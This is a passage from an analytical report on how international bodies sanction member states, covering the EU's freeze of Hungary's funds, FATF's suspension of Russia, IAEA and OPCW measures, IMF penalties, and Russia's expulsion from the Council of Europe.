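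| Recovery fund, with its "super milestones" | €10.4 billion in grants and loans, later cut to €10 billion | The Commission, after consulting a committee of national officials | The Commission provisionally cleared almost all of it in November 2026 |
| Cohesion conditions on fundamental rights | At first nearly all of about €22 billion | The Commission alone | The Commission released €10.2 billion in December 2023; in May 2026 it offered €2.2 billion more for reforms on academic freedom |

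The super milestones were 27 reforms that Hungary had to complete before it could receive any regular payment from the recovery fund. Many repeated the 17 anti-corruption measures, and four concerned the courts. Hungary received some advances that did not depend on these reforms, including €779.5 million in December 2023, according to a Commission text republished by PubAffairs Bruxelles. The cohesion conditions covered judicial independence, academic freedom, asylum, and a 2021 law that restricted what minors could see or read about homosexuality and changing sex.

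Under the conditionality regulation, the EU can put suspended money back into its budget only until the end of the second year after the one it was meant for. Hungary therefore lost about €1 billion in suspended funds for 2022 at the end of 2024, and about the same amount for 2023 a year later. This deadline makes the sanction harsher than a delay, because a government that reforms late cannot recover everything. It also weakens the sanction over time, because the EU can no longer offer the expired money in return for reforms.

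The EU blocked Poland's money only through recovery-fund milestones and cohesion conditions, and never imposed measures on Poland under the conditionality regulation. Maurice (2026), in *Hungary after Orbán*, a paper for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, puts the total blocked at €137 billion.

### A government that keeps its vote can bargain

Hungary still had its vote in the Council and the European Council, where many decisions need unanimity. In December 2022, while the Council was deciding how much money to freeze, Hungary held up an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies. It dropped both vetoes in the same round of negotiations that reduced the suspension from 65 to 55 percent.

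The Commission released a larger sum a year later. On 13 December 2023 it decided that a judicial reform Hungary had passed in May met the cohesion condition on independent courts, which freed €10.2 billion. EU leaders were due to discuss Ukraine the next day. Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) noted that Hungary's government had already indicated it would link decisions on Ukraine to its claim to some €30 billion in EU money. At the summit Orbán left the room so that the other 26 leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine, but he then used his veto to block €50 billion in aid to the country until February.

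The Commission maintained that it had simply applied the rules. The Parliament suspected a bargain and sued in March 2024 to have the release annulled. In February 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an advocate general whose opinions advise the Court but do not bind it, recommended annulment. In her view, the Commission had made the money available before the required laws were in force and being applied, and had not properly explained its decision.

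Hungary used its veto again in 2026 to hold up a €90 billion loan to Ukraine for two months. Its outgoing government gave way on 23 April, 11 days after Orbán lost an election (Liboreiro, 2026, *EU approves €90 billion loan for Ukraine after Hungary lifts controversial veto*). Freezing Hungary's funds cost the other governments no money, but because Hungary kept its vote, it could retaliate by delaying decisions they cared about more.

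### Orbán's defeat and the release of the money

On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in the Hungarian parliament, on a turnout of 79 percent. Magyar, who had once belonged to Orbán's party, Fidesz, took office on 9 May. With more than two-thirds of the seats, Tisza could amend the constitution alone.

On 29 May he and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, agreed on reforms that would give Hungary access to €16.4 billion. Of this, €10 billion would come from the recovery fund. The other €6.4 billion was cohesion money, of which €4.2 billion was still suspended under the conditionality regulation and €2.2 billion was tied to academic freedom, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU funding hinges on rule-of-law pledges and reforms*. Hungary would join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget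 and which Orbán had refused to join. It would also phase out the university foundations, revise its rules on public contracts and strengthen its anti-corruption agency, the Integrity Authority. Euronews noted that Hungary could still lose part of the recovery money if it missed the super milestones. Von der Leyen also wanted further steps on the 2021 law about homosexuality, which the government calls a child protection law.

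The recovery fund was the most urgent problem because members had to complete their reforms and investments by 31 August and the EU could make no payments after the end of the year. In April Maurice had thought it highly unlikely that a new government could obtain the whole amount. Hungary replaced its recovery plan, saying that rising costs and delays had made the old one impossible to carry out. The new plan in the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision amending the Implementing Decision of 15 December 2022* (2026) provides €6.5 billion in grants and €3.5 billion in loans. Hungary had to meet 24 of its milestones before any payment, down from 27 in the old plan. But the old plan had 368 milestones and targets in total, and Hungary's payment request covered only 127, so most of the cuts must have fallen on ordinary investments.

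The deadline shaped the plan in less welcome ways. In 2025 Orbán's government proposed moving a large share of the recovery money into the state development bank, and Hungarian watchdogs objected that this was a way to use up the money before the deadline. Magyar's plan also puts capital into that bank, to finance affordable housing, and into a company that will own trains.

Other reforms followed quickly. The Commission confirmed Hungary's entry into the European Public Prosecutor's Office on 10 July, according to *Hungary*, Wahl's (2026) chronology of the year's legal developments. Three days later parliament passed a constitutional amendment that removed the president, a Fidesz appointee, and restored powers to the Constitutional Court. But it also brought back an age limit that ended the terms of four of the court's judges.

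On 9 September Hungary notified the Commission that it had fixed the problems behind the 2022 suspension, according to the Law Society Gazette's *Hungary meets EU rule-of-law parameters* (2026). The Commission agreed, and on 13 October the Council lifted its measures and released the €4.2 billion. The Hungarian government said it had amended more than 100 laws by then. Students and researchers could return to the EU programmes in spring 2027, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). A decision after New Year would have cost Hungary another €1 billion.

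On 20 November the Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of the 127 milestones and targets for the recovery money. The exception was an interim report on how well certain tax rules were working. According to *EU Commission Gives Preliminary Green Light to Hungary’s EUR 10 bln Recovery* (Gaál 2026), the committee of national officials has four weeks to give its opinion, after which the Commission can approve payment for the 126. Hungary has two months to respond about the missing report, and if the Commission is still not satisfied, it will reduce the payment in proportion. Sources told Euronews that they expected a "minimal" reduction (*EU Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn recovery fund payment*, 2026).

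### How much did the frozen money achieve?

The EU froze the money, Hungarians voted Orbán out and the new government met the conditions, but this sequence does not by itself prove that the freeze worked. The freeze could have affected Orbán's own conduct, the voters' choice or the conduct of the next government, and the evidence differs for each.

Orbán's government passed the 2023 judicial reform and set up the Integrity Authority, concessions it would hardly have made without the money at stake. Amnesty International Hungary, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, K-Monitor and Transparency International Hungary reviewed the results in November 2025 in *Assessment of Hungary's compliance with conditions to access European Union funds*. They judged that Hungary had fully met 17 of the 27 super milestones, partly met nine and not met one, almost three years after all of them were due. This was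 worse than they had found a year earlier, and they described the government's approach as "ticking-the-box".

The Integrity Authority is an example of what they meant. Hungary created it as the EU required. The authority made about 50 recommendations in its report for 2024, and the government committed to concrete measures on two of them. In January 2025 police raided the authority, and prosecutors treated its president as a suspect over matters such as his wife's use of an official car. He denies wrongdoing, and the four organisations considered the raid disproportionate to the accusations. A requirement to create an institution is easy to verify, but a government can meet it and then make sure the institution achieves little.

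Orbán did not give way at all on asylum. The Court fined Hungary €1 million a day from June 2024 for ignoring a ruling on the rights of asylum seekers, and the fines had passed €600 million by the time he lost office. Like the rulers of Venezuela and Nicaragua, he had reason to fear full compliance, because independent prosecutors and open bidding for public contracts would have threatened the system that kept his party in power.

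The effect on voters is harder to judge. Maurice estimates that about €18 billion was still blocked in April 2026. He puts the recovery fund's €10.4 billion at 5.3 percent of Hungary's annual output, so €18 billion would be about 9 percent, although the EU would have paid it over several years. Magyar campaigned on getting this money released and presented the rule of law partly as a way to do so. The freeze probably helped him by giving voters a financial reason to care about judges and prosecutors.

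But Orbán had many other problems. Inflation had passed 20 percent before the Council suspended anything, and the economy then stagnated for years. In February 2024 the president resigned over her pardon of a man who had helped cover up child abuse, a scandal that brought Magyar into politics. Transparency International ranked Hungary as the most corrupt country in the EU for four years running, most recently level with Bulgaria. Poland's Law and Justice party also lost power, in October 2023, while much of the country's EU money was blocked. It too faced high inflation, had been in office for eight years, and had voters who were divided over abortion. Because both elections had so many causes, their results cannot be used to work out how many votes the frozen money changed.

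The money had its clearest effect after the election. It gave Magyar deadlines and a detailed list of requirements, and it is doubtful that any government would have changed more than 100 laws by September without them. But it did not determine the direction of his policy, because he had already promised to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, protect the courts and reform public contracts. So far the quick results have come mostly where the EU was asking for what he had promised anyway. Fast progress on conditions he had less reason to want would be stronger evidence that money changes a government's mind. Asylum is the best example, because Magyar opposes the EU's migration pact and has joined talks among governments that want stricter rules, according to Daily News Hungary.

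Honduras followed a similar course, returning to the OAS when a new president found that he could accept the conditions. But the EU kept Hungary as a member, with its obligations intact, for the whole dispute. In April 2026 the Court could therefore still rule against Hungary over the 2021 law. That was the first judgment to find that a member had breached the values in Article 2 themselves, and it needed no vote by governments.

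### When to lift a sanction

Poland is the main warning against lifting sanctions early. Donald Tusk's coalition replaced Law and Justice in December 2023 and presented a plan to restore independent courts. In 2024 the Commission released the €137 billion and closed the Article 7 case, relying on that plan and on changes the previous government had made. By April 2026 Poland had not carried out much of the plan. Tusk lacked the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, and two successive presidents allied with Law and Justice blocked his reforms. Maurice notes that about a third of Polish judges, and 60 percent of those on the Supreme Court, owed their appointments to a council that the EU's Court does not regard as lawfully established.

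Maurice argues that by releasing all the money at once, the EU gave up its leverage to secure the remaining reforms. It could in theory freeze the money again, but that would be awkward while the same friendly government was in office. Critics also suspected favouritism, since Tusk and von der Leyen both belong to the European People's Party (EPP). In May 2026, the law professors John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele drew the same lesson as Maurice for Hungary, and wanted the EU to pay only when the new laws were "actually being applied", Wahl reports.

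The reply is that a reforming government needs results to show its voters, and if it cannot deliver the money it promised, the party that caused the trouble may return. Maurice also accepts this danger. The Polish case supports the reply more than critics of the reply admit, because the people obstructing reform did not need the money. A president who wanted Tusk to fail would have been unlikely to sign Tusk's bills to help him obtain EU funds, and might even have welcomed a longer freeze.

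Maurice proposes releasing the money in stages as the government completes each reform, and adjusting the stages if the government lacks the votes for some of them. This would have suited Poland, where Tusk could have received part of the money for the reforms he was able to make while the rest remained as an incentive. There was less reason for leniency in Hungary, because Magyar had the majority that Tusk lacked and, after August, a president elected by his own party.

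The EU was stricter with Hungary than it had been with Poland, because it waited for laws instead of accepting a plan. But the recovery fund's closing date left room for only one payment, so the EU could not wait long enough to see how the laws worked. In July the Commission still reported few prosecutions and final judgments in high-level corruption cases. The new recovery plan is meant to make up for this with audit rules and a monitoring committee that will continue after 2026, and half of the committee is drawn from independent civil society. The Council could also use the conditionality regulation again if Hungary slipped back, and it would now have a precedent for doing so.

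The Article 7 case remains open. Hungary's ministers reported on their reforms to the Council in May and June, and Magyar hoped the case would close by October or November. The EPP, to which his party belongs, argued in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* (EPP Group) that the country was no longer breaching the EU's values. In September, Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026) suggested that members of the European Parliament were ready to agree. But on 7 December, Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) reported that Socialist members were demanding further democratic reforms, and that the question had become tied to negotiations over the Parliament's senior posts.

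The treaty does not state clearly how such a case ends. The Commission closed the Polish case by withdrawing its own proposal, and Maurice thinks the Parliament, which started the Hungarian case, should decide by a vote. Hungary has kept all its rights, so the delay does it little harm beyond some embarrassment. The Socialists, meanwhile, can keep asking for reforms after the EU has released most of the money.

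## Suspension in technical bodies: finance, nuclear and chemical weapons

Hungary remained subject to the EU's courts and auditors while the EU froze its money. Bodies that set technical standards, share information or inspect weapons sites have an even greater need to monitor their members, especially any that have broken the rules. If a suspended state responds by turning inspectors away or withholding data, the other members are less likely to detect its next breach, so p in the deterrence condition falls.

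### Russia and the money-laundering standards

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), based in Paris, writes the rules that governments and banks use against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. It has about 40 members, and more than 200 countries and territories apply its standards, most of them through regional bodies. Experts from member countries assess other members' laws and how well those laws work. FATF has no founding treaty and decides by consensus.

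FATF demoted Russia in stages before suspending it. In June 2022, four months after the invasion of Ukraine, FATF barred Russia from leadership posts, from decisions on standards and from assessing other countries. In October it also barred Russia from its project teams. On 24 February 2023 it suspended Russia, its first suspension of a member. Russia can no longer attend meetings or influence policy, and FATF's president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, described it as "isolated from the work that we do" (O'Donoghue, 2025, *FATF explains why it has not blacklisted Russia*).

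Under the suspension statement, FATF (2023), Russia remains accountable for applying the standards and must keep paying its dues. It keeps its rights in the Eurasian Group, the regional body that includes China, India and several Central Asian states. Members consider at each plenary, normally three times a year, whether to lift or change the restrictions, but the statement sets no conditions for reinstatement.

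FATF did not explain why it left the regional link in place. It could hardly have removed Russia from the Eurasian Group, which is a separate organisation with its own members, and the link keeps Russia in a network whose members have to accept assessments. The link also lets Russia take part indirectly. The group's secretariat attended the plenary that suspended Russia (EAG, 2023). Russia held the group's presidency in 2024, and its financial monitoring service cited this as proof that Russia was still active in the FATF network, according to Report.az's *FATF maintains Russia's suspended membership status* (2024). In June 2026 FATF launched a consultative group of the regional bodies' chairs, and a future Russian chair of the Eurasian Group would presumably claim a place in it.

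### Why a suspended member is not on the blacklist

FATF also keeps two lists of countries with weak controls, and any country can appear on them, member or not. FATF (2026) says countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix their weaknesses by a deadline. The "black list" is for countries with serious deficiencies, and in October 2026 it still consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). FATF asks all countries to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to check business with Myanmar more closely.

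De Anda Madrazo called suspension and listing "independent processes". FATF suspended Russia because the war violated FATF's principles of international cooperation and mutual respect, without finding that Russian banks were badly supervised. A listing follows from defects in a country's financial system and does far more damage than suspension. According to *Russia added to the EU's 'blacklist' of money-laundering jurisdictions* (2025), by the Warsaw research institute OSW, a FATF blacklisting of Russia would oblige around 200 countries and territories to apply extra checks to transactions with Russians.

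Ukraine first asked FATF to list Russia in April 2022, RBC-Ukraine reported. An internal group reviews the evidence for such a request before it goes to the full membership. In 2023 Ukraine's Ministry of Finance complained of reported Russian attempts to blackmail members into "vocally" opposing a listing. China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa rejected the proposal to list Russia in October 2024, according to a Reuters report cited in O'Donoghue's *Russia avoids FATF’s ‘blacklist’ despite Ukraine pressure*.

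FATF works by consensus, so the same four governments must at least have acquiesced in the suspension. It placed almost no burden on them, whereas a listing would have made their own banks examine every Russian payment. FATF suspended Russia but did not list it, as the deterrence model would predict.

FATF's October 2026 plenary again left Russia suspended but off its lists. In November Olga Polyakova, a deputy governor of Russia's central bank, told a parliamentary committee that opponents had nominated Russia for listing 14 times without any formal grounds (PRIME, *Банк России готовится к комиссии ФАТФ в 2028 году*, 2026). That would be one request for every regular plenary since April 2022. By then some Ukrainian frustration was directed at Ukraine's own authorities. In *Чому Росія випала з поля зору FATF*, Ivanov (2026) blamed mistakes by the country's financial monitoring service for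 FATF losing sight of Russia.

Polyakova also said that the central bank was preparing very seriously for a FATF assessment in 2028, because trade with friendly countries depended on it. President Putin said on 1 December that Russia follows the international standards (RIA Novosti, 2026). Russia has therefore not treated its suspension as a release from the rules. But the reason Polyakova gave was access to foreign banks, which a listing would threaten and suspension alone does not.

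### What the EU could still see

The EU had until then largely followed FATF's lists. In July 2025, under pressure from the European Parliament, the Commission committed to reviewing by the end of the year any country that FATF had suspended but not listed. Only Russia fitted that description. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/46*, adopted in December 2025 and in force since late January 2026, created a new category of high-risk country for such cases, with Russia as its only entry. EU banks must now apply stricter checks to dealings with Russia. FATF's suspension thus had a legal effect that FATF had not given it, because a group of members used it to trigger their own penalty.

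The penalty is smaller than a FATF listing would be. OSW notes that Russia's share of the EU's external trade had already fallen to about 1 percent. It expects the penalty to have more effect on banks in countries such as China, India and the United Arab Emirates, which may cut back Russian business to protect their relations with European banks.

In explaining its decision, the European Commission found that Russia's financial intelligence unit answers directly to the president, that information on who really owns companies had become harder to obtain, and that Russia's rules on crypto-assets did not meet FATF standards. Russia had also restricted cooperation with countries it calls unfriendly, many of them in the EU. The Commission had to rely on a preliminary analysis of immediately available information. According to internal documents obtained by Politico and cited by UNITED24 Media,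 the lack of information from Moscow had complicated the work.

So the other members now know less about Russia than they did, but it is hard to attribute this to the suspension alone, because war and sanctions had already given Russia reasons to stop sharing financial data with Europe. FATF will next examine Russia thoroughly in its 2028 assessment, which will depend on what Russia lets the assessors see.

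### The nuclear agency's unused power

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, helps states use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. All members sit in its General Conference, and a Board of Governors of 35 states takes most decisions on inspections. Article XII.C of its Statute sets out what happens when a state breaks its commitments:

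1. Inspectors report the violation to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board.
2. The Board calls on the state to correct the violation at once. It must also inform all members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
3. If the state does not fully correct the violation within a reasonable time, the Board can reduce or stop nuclear assistance to it, including assistance from other members. It can also call for the return of material and equipment that the agency or its members have supplied.
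4. The agency can suspend the state's rights and privileges of membership under Article XIX.

Under Article XIX, a member whose unpaid dues reach two years' contributions loses its vote, much as at the UN. A member that has "persistently violated" the Statute, or an agreement made under it, can lose all its membership rights if the Board recommends this and two-thirds of the members voting in the General Conference agree. The Conference has never suspended a member for violations, and the Statute contains no power to expel one.

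The Board cut assistance to North Korea in June 1994, and North Korea left the agency within days. In 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, the Board stopped or limited 22 of the agency's 55 aid projects involving the country. Losing aid is a modest penalty for a state that wants a bomb, because the aid often consists of training or medical projects, and the state may be able to enrich uranium with equipment it built or bought itself. A call to return nuclear material works only if the government is willing to ship it.

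Suspending a member under Article XIX need not legally end inspections, because the state's duty to admit inspectors comes from a separate safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which stays in force even if the state loses its vote. Even withdrawal from the IAEA leaves contractual obligations for nuclear projects intact under Article XVIII. Members have still had good reasons not to use the power to suspend. A suspended government may shut inspectors out anyway, and the Board can instead refer the state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions that hurt more than losing a seat.

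Keeping a state's rights intact does not guarantee access either. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency while still a full member.

### South Africa and Israel in Vienna

Members who wanted to punish a state without using Article XIX found other ways, as the UN General Assembly had in 1974. The IAEA's Statute reserves seats on the Board for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, including the leading one in each region. South Africa had held the African seat since the agency's early years. In 1977 the Board gave it to Egypt, although South Africa's nuclear industry was plainly more advanced. In 1979 the General Conference, meeting in New Delhi, rejected the South African delegation's credentials over apartheid and the country's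 nuclear policy.

South Africa remained a member, and inspectors kept visiting the sites that its safeguards agreements covered, such as a research reactor supplied by the United States. But no agreement covered the pilot plant where it was enriching uranium for weapons. South Africa had kept that plant closed to inspectors while it still sat on the Board, so losing its seat did not cause the gap in inspections. There is also little sign that the loss slowed the weapons programme. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them around 1990, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and disclosed the programme in 1993. It returned to the General Conference in 1994, after the end of apartheid.

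In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was under IAEA safeguards. That September the General Conference suspended technical assistance to Israel and agreed to consider, the following year, whether to suspend its membership rights. In 1982 the proposal to suspend Israel failed to win the two-thirds majority it needed. Israel's opponents then challenged its credentials, a step that needed only a simple majority, and won by 41 to 39, with 5 abstentions.

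The vote passed by a majority of two, without the support needed to make the penalty last. It came on the last day of the session, so Israel missed very little. But the United States, which paid about a quarter of the budget, walked out, stopped taking part in the agency and withheld money. It returned in early 1983, after the Director General, Hans Blix, confirmed that Israel was still a full member with the right to participate. For those few months, the agency lost the cooperation of its largest contributor, whose money, experts and intelligence helped it monitor other countries.

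### Syria and chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons, which has 193 parties. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. Inspectors soon doubted that it had declared everything.

In April 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. That July the 41-state Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons and the sites where it had made and stored those used in the attacks, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of this. Article XII of the treaty allows the full Conference, on the Council's recommendation, to restrict or suspend the rights of a state that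 fails to correct a breach by the deadline.

The Conference used the power for the first time on 21 April 2021, by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. The majority was 85 percent of the votes cast. If abstentions had counted, it would have been 64 percent, just short of the required two-thirds. Syria lost the right to vote in the Conference and the Council, to stand for election to the Council, and to hold any office in the organisation. The OPCW calls this a suspension of rights, but in substance it was a demotion, because Syria could still attend and speak.

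The decision left all of Syria's duties in place. The OPCW continued to inspect two sites of Syria's military research centre and to investigate alleged attacks. In January 2023 its investigators attributed another attack, which had killed 43 people in the town of Douma in 2018, to the Syrian air force. But Syria became less cooperative. In the months after the vote it refused a visa to the lead expert of the team examining its declaration, which stalled full talks for roughly two years. The government had been obstructing that team since long before 2021, so the vote was probably mostly an excuse.

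The Conference decided that Syria would regain its rights once the Director-General reported that it had completed the measures the Council had asked for in 2020. This is a much clearer test than those that the G7 set for Russia or that the United States set for South Africa. It depends on what has happened to the weapons, not on who governs the country, so the fall of President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 did not by itself meet it.

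The new government invited the OPCW in, and the organisation's Director-General, Fernando Arias, visited Damascus in February 2025. The following month the foreign minister promised the Executive Council that Syria would destroy whatever remained of its chemical weapons programme. Inspectors began visiting sites that Assad's government had never declared. The organisation suspected that more than 100 sites had been involved in the programme, while the old government had admitted to 27. Four years without a vote had not led Syria to give such access, which came, as in Honduras, from new rulers who had no reason to protect what their predecessors had done.

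### The International Monetary Fund's ladder

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that run short of foreign currency and requires all its members to supply economic data. Article XXVI of its founding agreement sets out three penalties for a member that does not meet its obligations. The Fund must wait a reasonable period after each penalty before imposing the next.

| Step | Majority required | What the member loses |
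|---|---|---|
| Declaration of ineligibility | A simple majority of votes cast in the Executive Board | Access to the Fund's general lending |
| Suspension of voting rights | 70 percent of total voting power | Its votes and its part in choosing the Fund's directors |
| Compulsory withdrawal | A majority of governors, holding 85 percent of total voting power | Its membership |

The first two steps are demotions and the third is expulsion, despite its name. Members vote in proportion to their financial shares, and the United States has about 16.5 percent, so it can block an expulsion alone but needs allies to block a loss of votes. The middle step was added in 1992. Before then, the Fund had no step between cutting off a member's loans and expelling it, and cutting off loans means little to a country the Fund has already stopped lending to.

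The Fund has since suspended the votes of Sudan in 1993, Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) in 1994 and Zimbabwe in 2003, all for unpaid debts. It also began proceedings to expel Sudan and Zimbabwe, but stopped when they resumed payments. It restored the three countries' votes in 2000, 2002 and 2010 respectively. Sudan regained its vote by paying regularly and cooperating, though it did not clear its arrears until 2021. Sudan and Zimbabwe also had other reasons to settle, since lenders and donors tend to wait for the Fund's approval. But raising penalties in steps let the Fund increase the pressure while its economists kept visiting and the debtor still had something to lose.

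Members can also punish another member for bad information without taking away any of its rights. In 2013 the Fund censured Argentina for publishing inaccurate figures on inflation and growth, a formal rebuke that could have led to ineligibility. Argentina introduced a new price index the next year. The Fund lifted the censure in 2016, after a new government rebuilt the statistics office.

The Fund has forced only one country to withdraw, under an earlier version of its rules. Czechoslovakia, then under communist rule, changed the value of its currency in 1953 without consulting the Fund and refused to supply economic data, which it treated as secret. The Fund declared it ineligible to borrow and then, at the end of 1954, expelled it for withholding the data. Until it rejoined in 1990, almost 36 years later, it had no duty to send the Fund this data.

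## Expulsion: Russia and the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe's expulsion of Russia in March 2022 did more harm than Czechoslovakia's removal from the International Monetary Fund. More than 140 million people lost the right to take their government to an international court over anything it did to them after September 2022.

Ten states founded the Council of Europe in 1949 to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the EU, and in early 2022 its 47 members included Russia, Turkey and Ukraine. Governments make the Council's decisions in its Committee of Ministers, usually through their ambassadors. Members of national parliaments sit in its Parliamentary Assembly, which gives opinions and elects the judges of the European Court of Human Rights. The Court, in Strasbourg, hears complaints against governments under the European Convention on Human Rights,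 a treaty that all members have joined.

### What Article 8 allows

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's founding treaty, the Statute, obliges members to accept human rights and the rule of law and to cooperate sincerely. If a member seriously violates it, Article 8 gives the Committee of Ministers these powers:

1. It may suspend the member's rights of representation.
2. It may ask the member to withdraw.
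3. If the member refuses, the Committee may end its membership from any date it chooses.

Such decisions need two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members, which meant at least 24 votes in 2022. Unlike under the EU's Article 7, a single ally therefore cannot protect an offender.

A state withdraws under Article 7 of the Statute, whether or not the Committee has asked it to. It leaves at the end of the year if it gives notice by the end of September, and at the end of the following year if it gives notice later. The notice period therefore ranges from three to fifteen months.

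Greece used this exit in 1969. Army officers had seized power there two years earlier, and Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case against the new government. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the Court did, found that the regime had no valid grounds for suspending rights and that its police tortured prisoners. Some governments wanted Greece out, hoping this would hasten the return of democracy, while others feared losing all influence over the country.

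On 12 December 1969 the ministers met in Paris to vote on suspending Greece. Its foreign minister announced that Greece was leaving, and the others dropped the vote. Greece stopped taking part at once, though it legally remained a member until the end of 1970. The regime survived for more than four years after that meeting. It fell in July 1974, after backing a coup in Cyprus that led Turkey to invade. Greece rejoined that November.

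### Russia loses its vote and gets it back

Russia joined the Council in 1996, during its first war in Chechnya, although many people thought it was not ready. David Atkinson, a British member of the Assembly, argued that the other members could always suspend Russia if it failed to meet its obligations. In April 2000, during the second Chechen war, the Assembly took away the Russian delegates' votes and returned them nine months later.

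The Assembly removed the Russian delegates' votes again on 10 April 2014, by 145 to 21 with 22 abstentions, after the annexation of Crimea, for which Russia also lost its place in the G8. It barred them from leadership posts and election monitoring too. But the Committee of Ministers took no similar step, so Russia kept its vote among the governments. The Russian delegates walked out, and from 2016 Russia sent no delegation, which avoided the risk that the Assembly would reject one.

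In 2017 Russia withheld two-thirds of its dues, and in 2018 it again refused to pay. Its dues were about €33 million a year, roughly 7 percent of the budget, and the Council began to plan for job cuts. The Committee could have suspended Russia for non-payment under Article 9 of the Statute, but the members gave way. In June 2019 the Assembly changed its rules so that it could no longer remove a delegation's right to vote, speak or be represented when checking credentials. It then accepted a new Russian delegation by 116 votes to 62, with 15 abstentions. Russia resumed its payments while still holding Crimea.

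Supporters of the return argued that Russia might otherwise leave, and that ordinary Russians would then lose access to the Court. It also made little sense for a state to have full rights in one of the Council's main bodies but not the other. Russian politicians had begun to claim that judges elected in their delegation's absence had no authority over Russia. The claim was legally weak, since the Convention requires only that the Assembly elect the judges, but it gave Russia an excuse to ignore rulings.

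Opponents replied that Russia had met none of the demands over Crimea and was getting its votes back because it had stopped paying. Ukraine's delegates left in protest. Volodymyr Zelensky, who had become president a month before Russia's return, brought it up when he addressed the Assembly in October 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe declares current regime in Russian Federation*.

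The supporters were right that access to the Court was worth keeping, and Russians went on using it. But Russia's return did not make its government more cooperative. In February 2021 it refused to obey the Court's order to release the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The members had also shown that they would give up a sanction when keeping it cost them money. This lowered the chance that they would act on a later breach, which is q in the deterrence condition.

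The dispute also produced a joint procedure, which the Assembly and the Committee adopted in early 2020 so that they would not again sanction a state separately. Either body or the Council's Secretary General can start it. Senior officials visit the state and try to agree on a plan for correcting the violation. If this fails, the Committee decides whether to use Article 8. The procedure suits a dispute over courts or political prisoners better than an invasion, and in February 2022 the governments consulted the Assembly's leaders and went straight to Article 8.

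### Twenty days in 2022

- **24 February:** Russia invaded Ukraine, and the Committee called on it to stop at once.
- **25 February:** The Committee suspended Russia's rights of representation.
- **10 March:** The Committee asked the Assembly for its opinion on going further.
- **15 March:** Russia gave notice that it was withdrawing and said that it intended to denounce the Convention. The same day the Assembly voted unanimously for an opinion, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Consequences of the Russian Federation's aggression against Ukraine* (2022), that the Committee should ask Russia to leave immediately and, if it refused, end its membership as soon as possible.
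- **16 March:** The Committee decided that Russia was no longer a member as of that day.

Russia and the Committee had each acted to end Russia's membership. The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)2* (2022) mentions Russia's notice of withdrawal but bases the decision on Article 8, so Russia was expelled.

The expulsion ended Russia's membership, and some of its duties, earlier than its own notice would have. That notice would have taken effect on 31 December 2022, and until then Russia would have remained a suspended member and owed a full year's dues. By expelling it in March, the Committee reduced the dues to about a fifth. The Convention would also have bound Russia at least until the end of the year, unless Russia had carried out its plan to denounce the Convention separately, which takes six months.

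The governments evidently thought the message was worth this drawback. The law professor Konstantinos Magliveras pointed out on Völkerrechtsblog that an expulsion looks like a punishment for breaking the rules, whereas a withdrawal would have let Russia present itself as defending its national interests. Greece had escaped a formal sanction by leaving first, but the members did not let Russia do the same.

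Magliveras doubted that the governments had followed Article 8 correctly. The Committee never asked Russia to withdraw, although the text allows expulsion only after a member fails to comply with such a request. Russia could even argue that it had already done what a request would have required, because it had announced its departure the day before its expulsion. The governments could answer that after this announcement a request would have been an empty formality. The Statute does not settle the point, and it gives an expelled state no court in which to raise it. Russia also had no chance to defend itself before its suspension or expulsion, which Magliveras considered a serious flaw in a body devoted to the rule of law.

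### What still bound Russia

Agence Europe (2022) reported that on the day of the expulsion the Court stopped examining some 17,000 pending Russian cases while it decided whether it still had jurisdiction over them. The Court then applied the Convention's six-month notice period for denunciation, so the treaty covered Russian acts until 16 September 2022, although it could have concluded that the Convention had ended with Russia's membership. The Committee confirmed this date in the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)3* (2022), which set out what the expulsion entailed. The table combines its terms with those of the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)1 on legal and financial consequences of the suspension* (2022).

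| | Suspended, from 25 February | Expelled, from 16 March | After 16 September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat in the Committee and Assembly | No | No | No |
| Dues | Russia still owed them | Russia owed only arrears and its share up to 16 March | The same |
| Convention applied to new acts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duty to carry out judgments | Yes | Yes | Yes, for acts up to 16 September |
| Russian judge on the Court | Yes | Yes | No |

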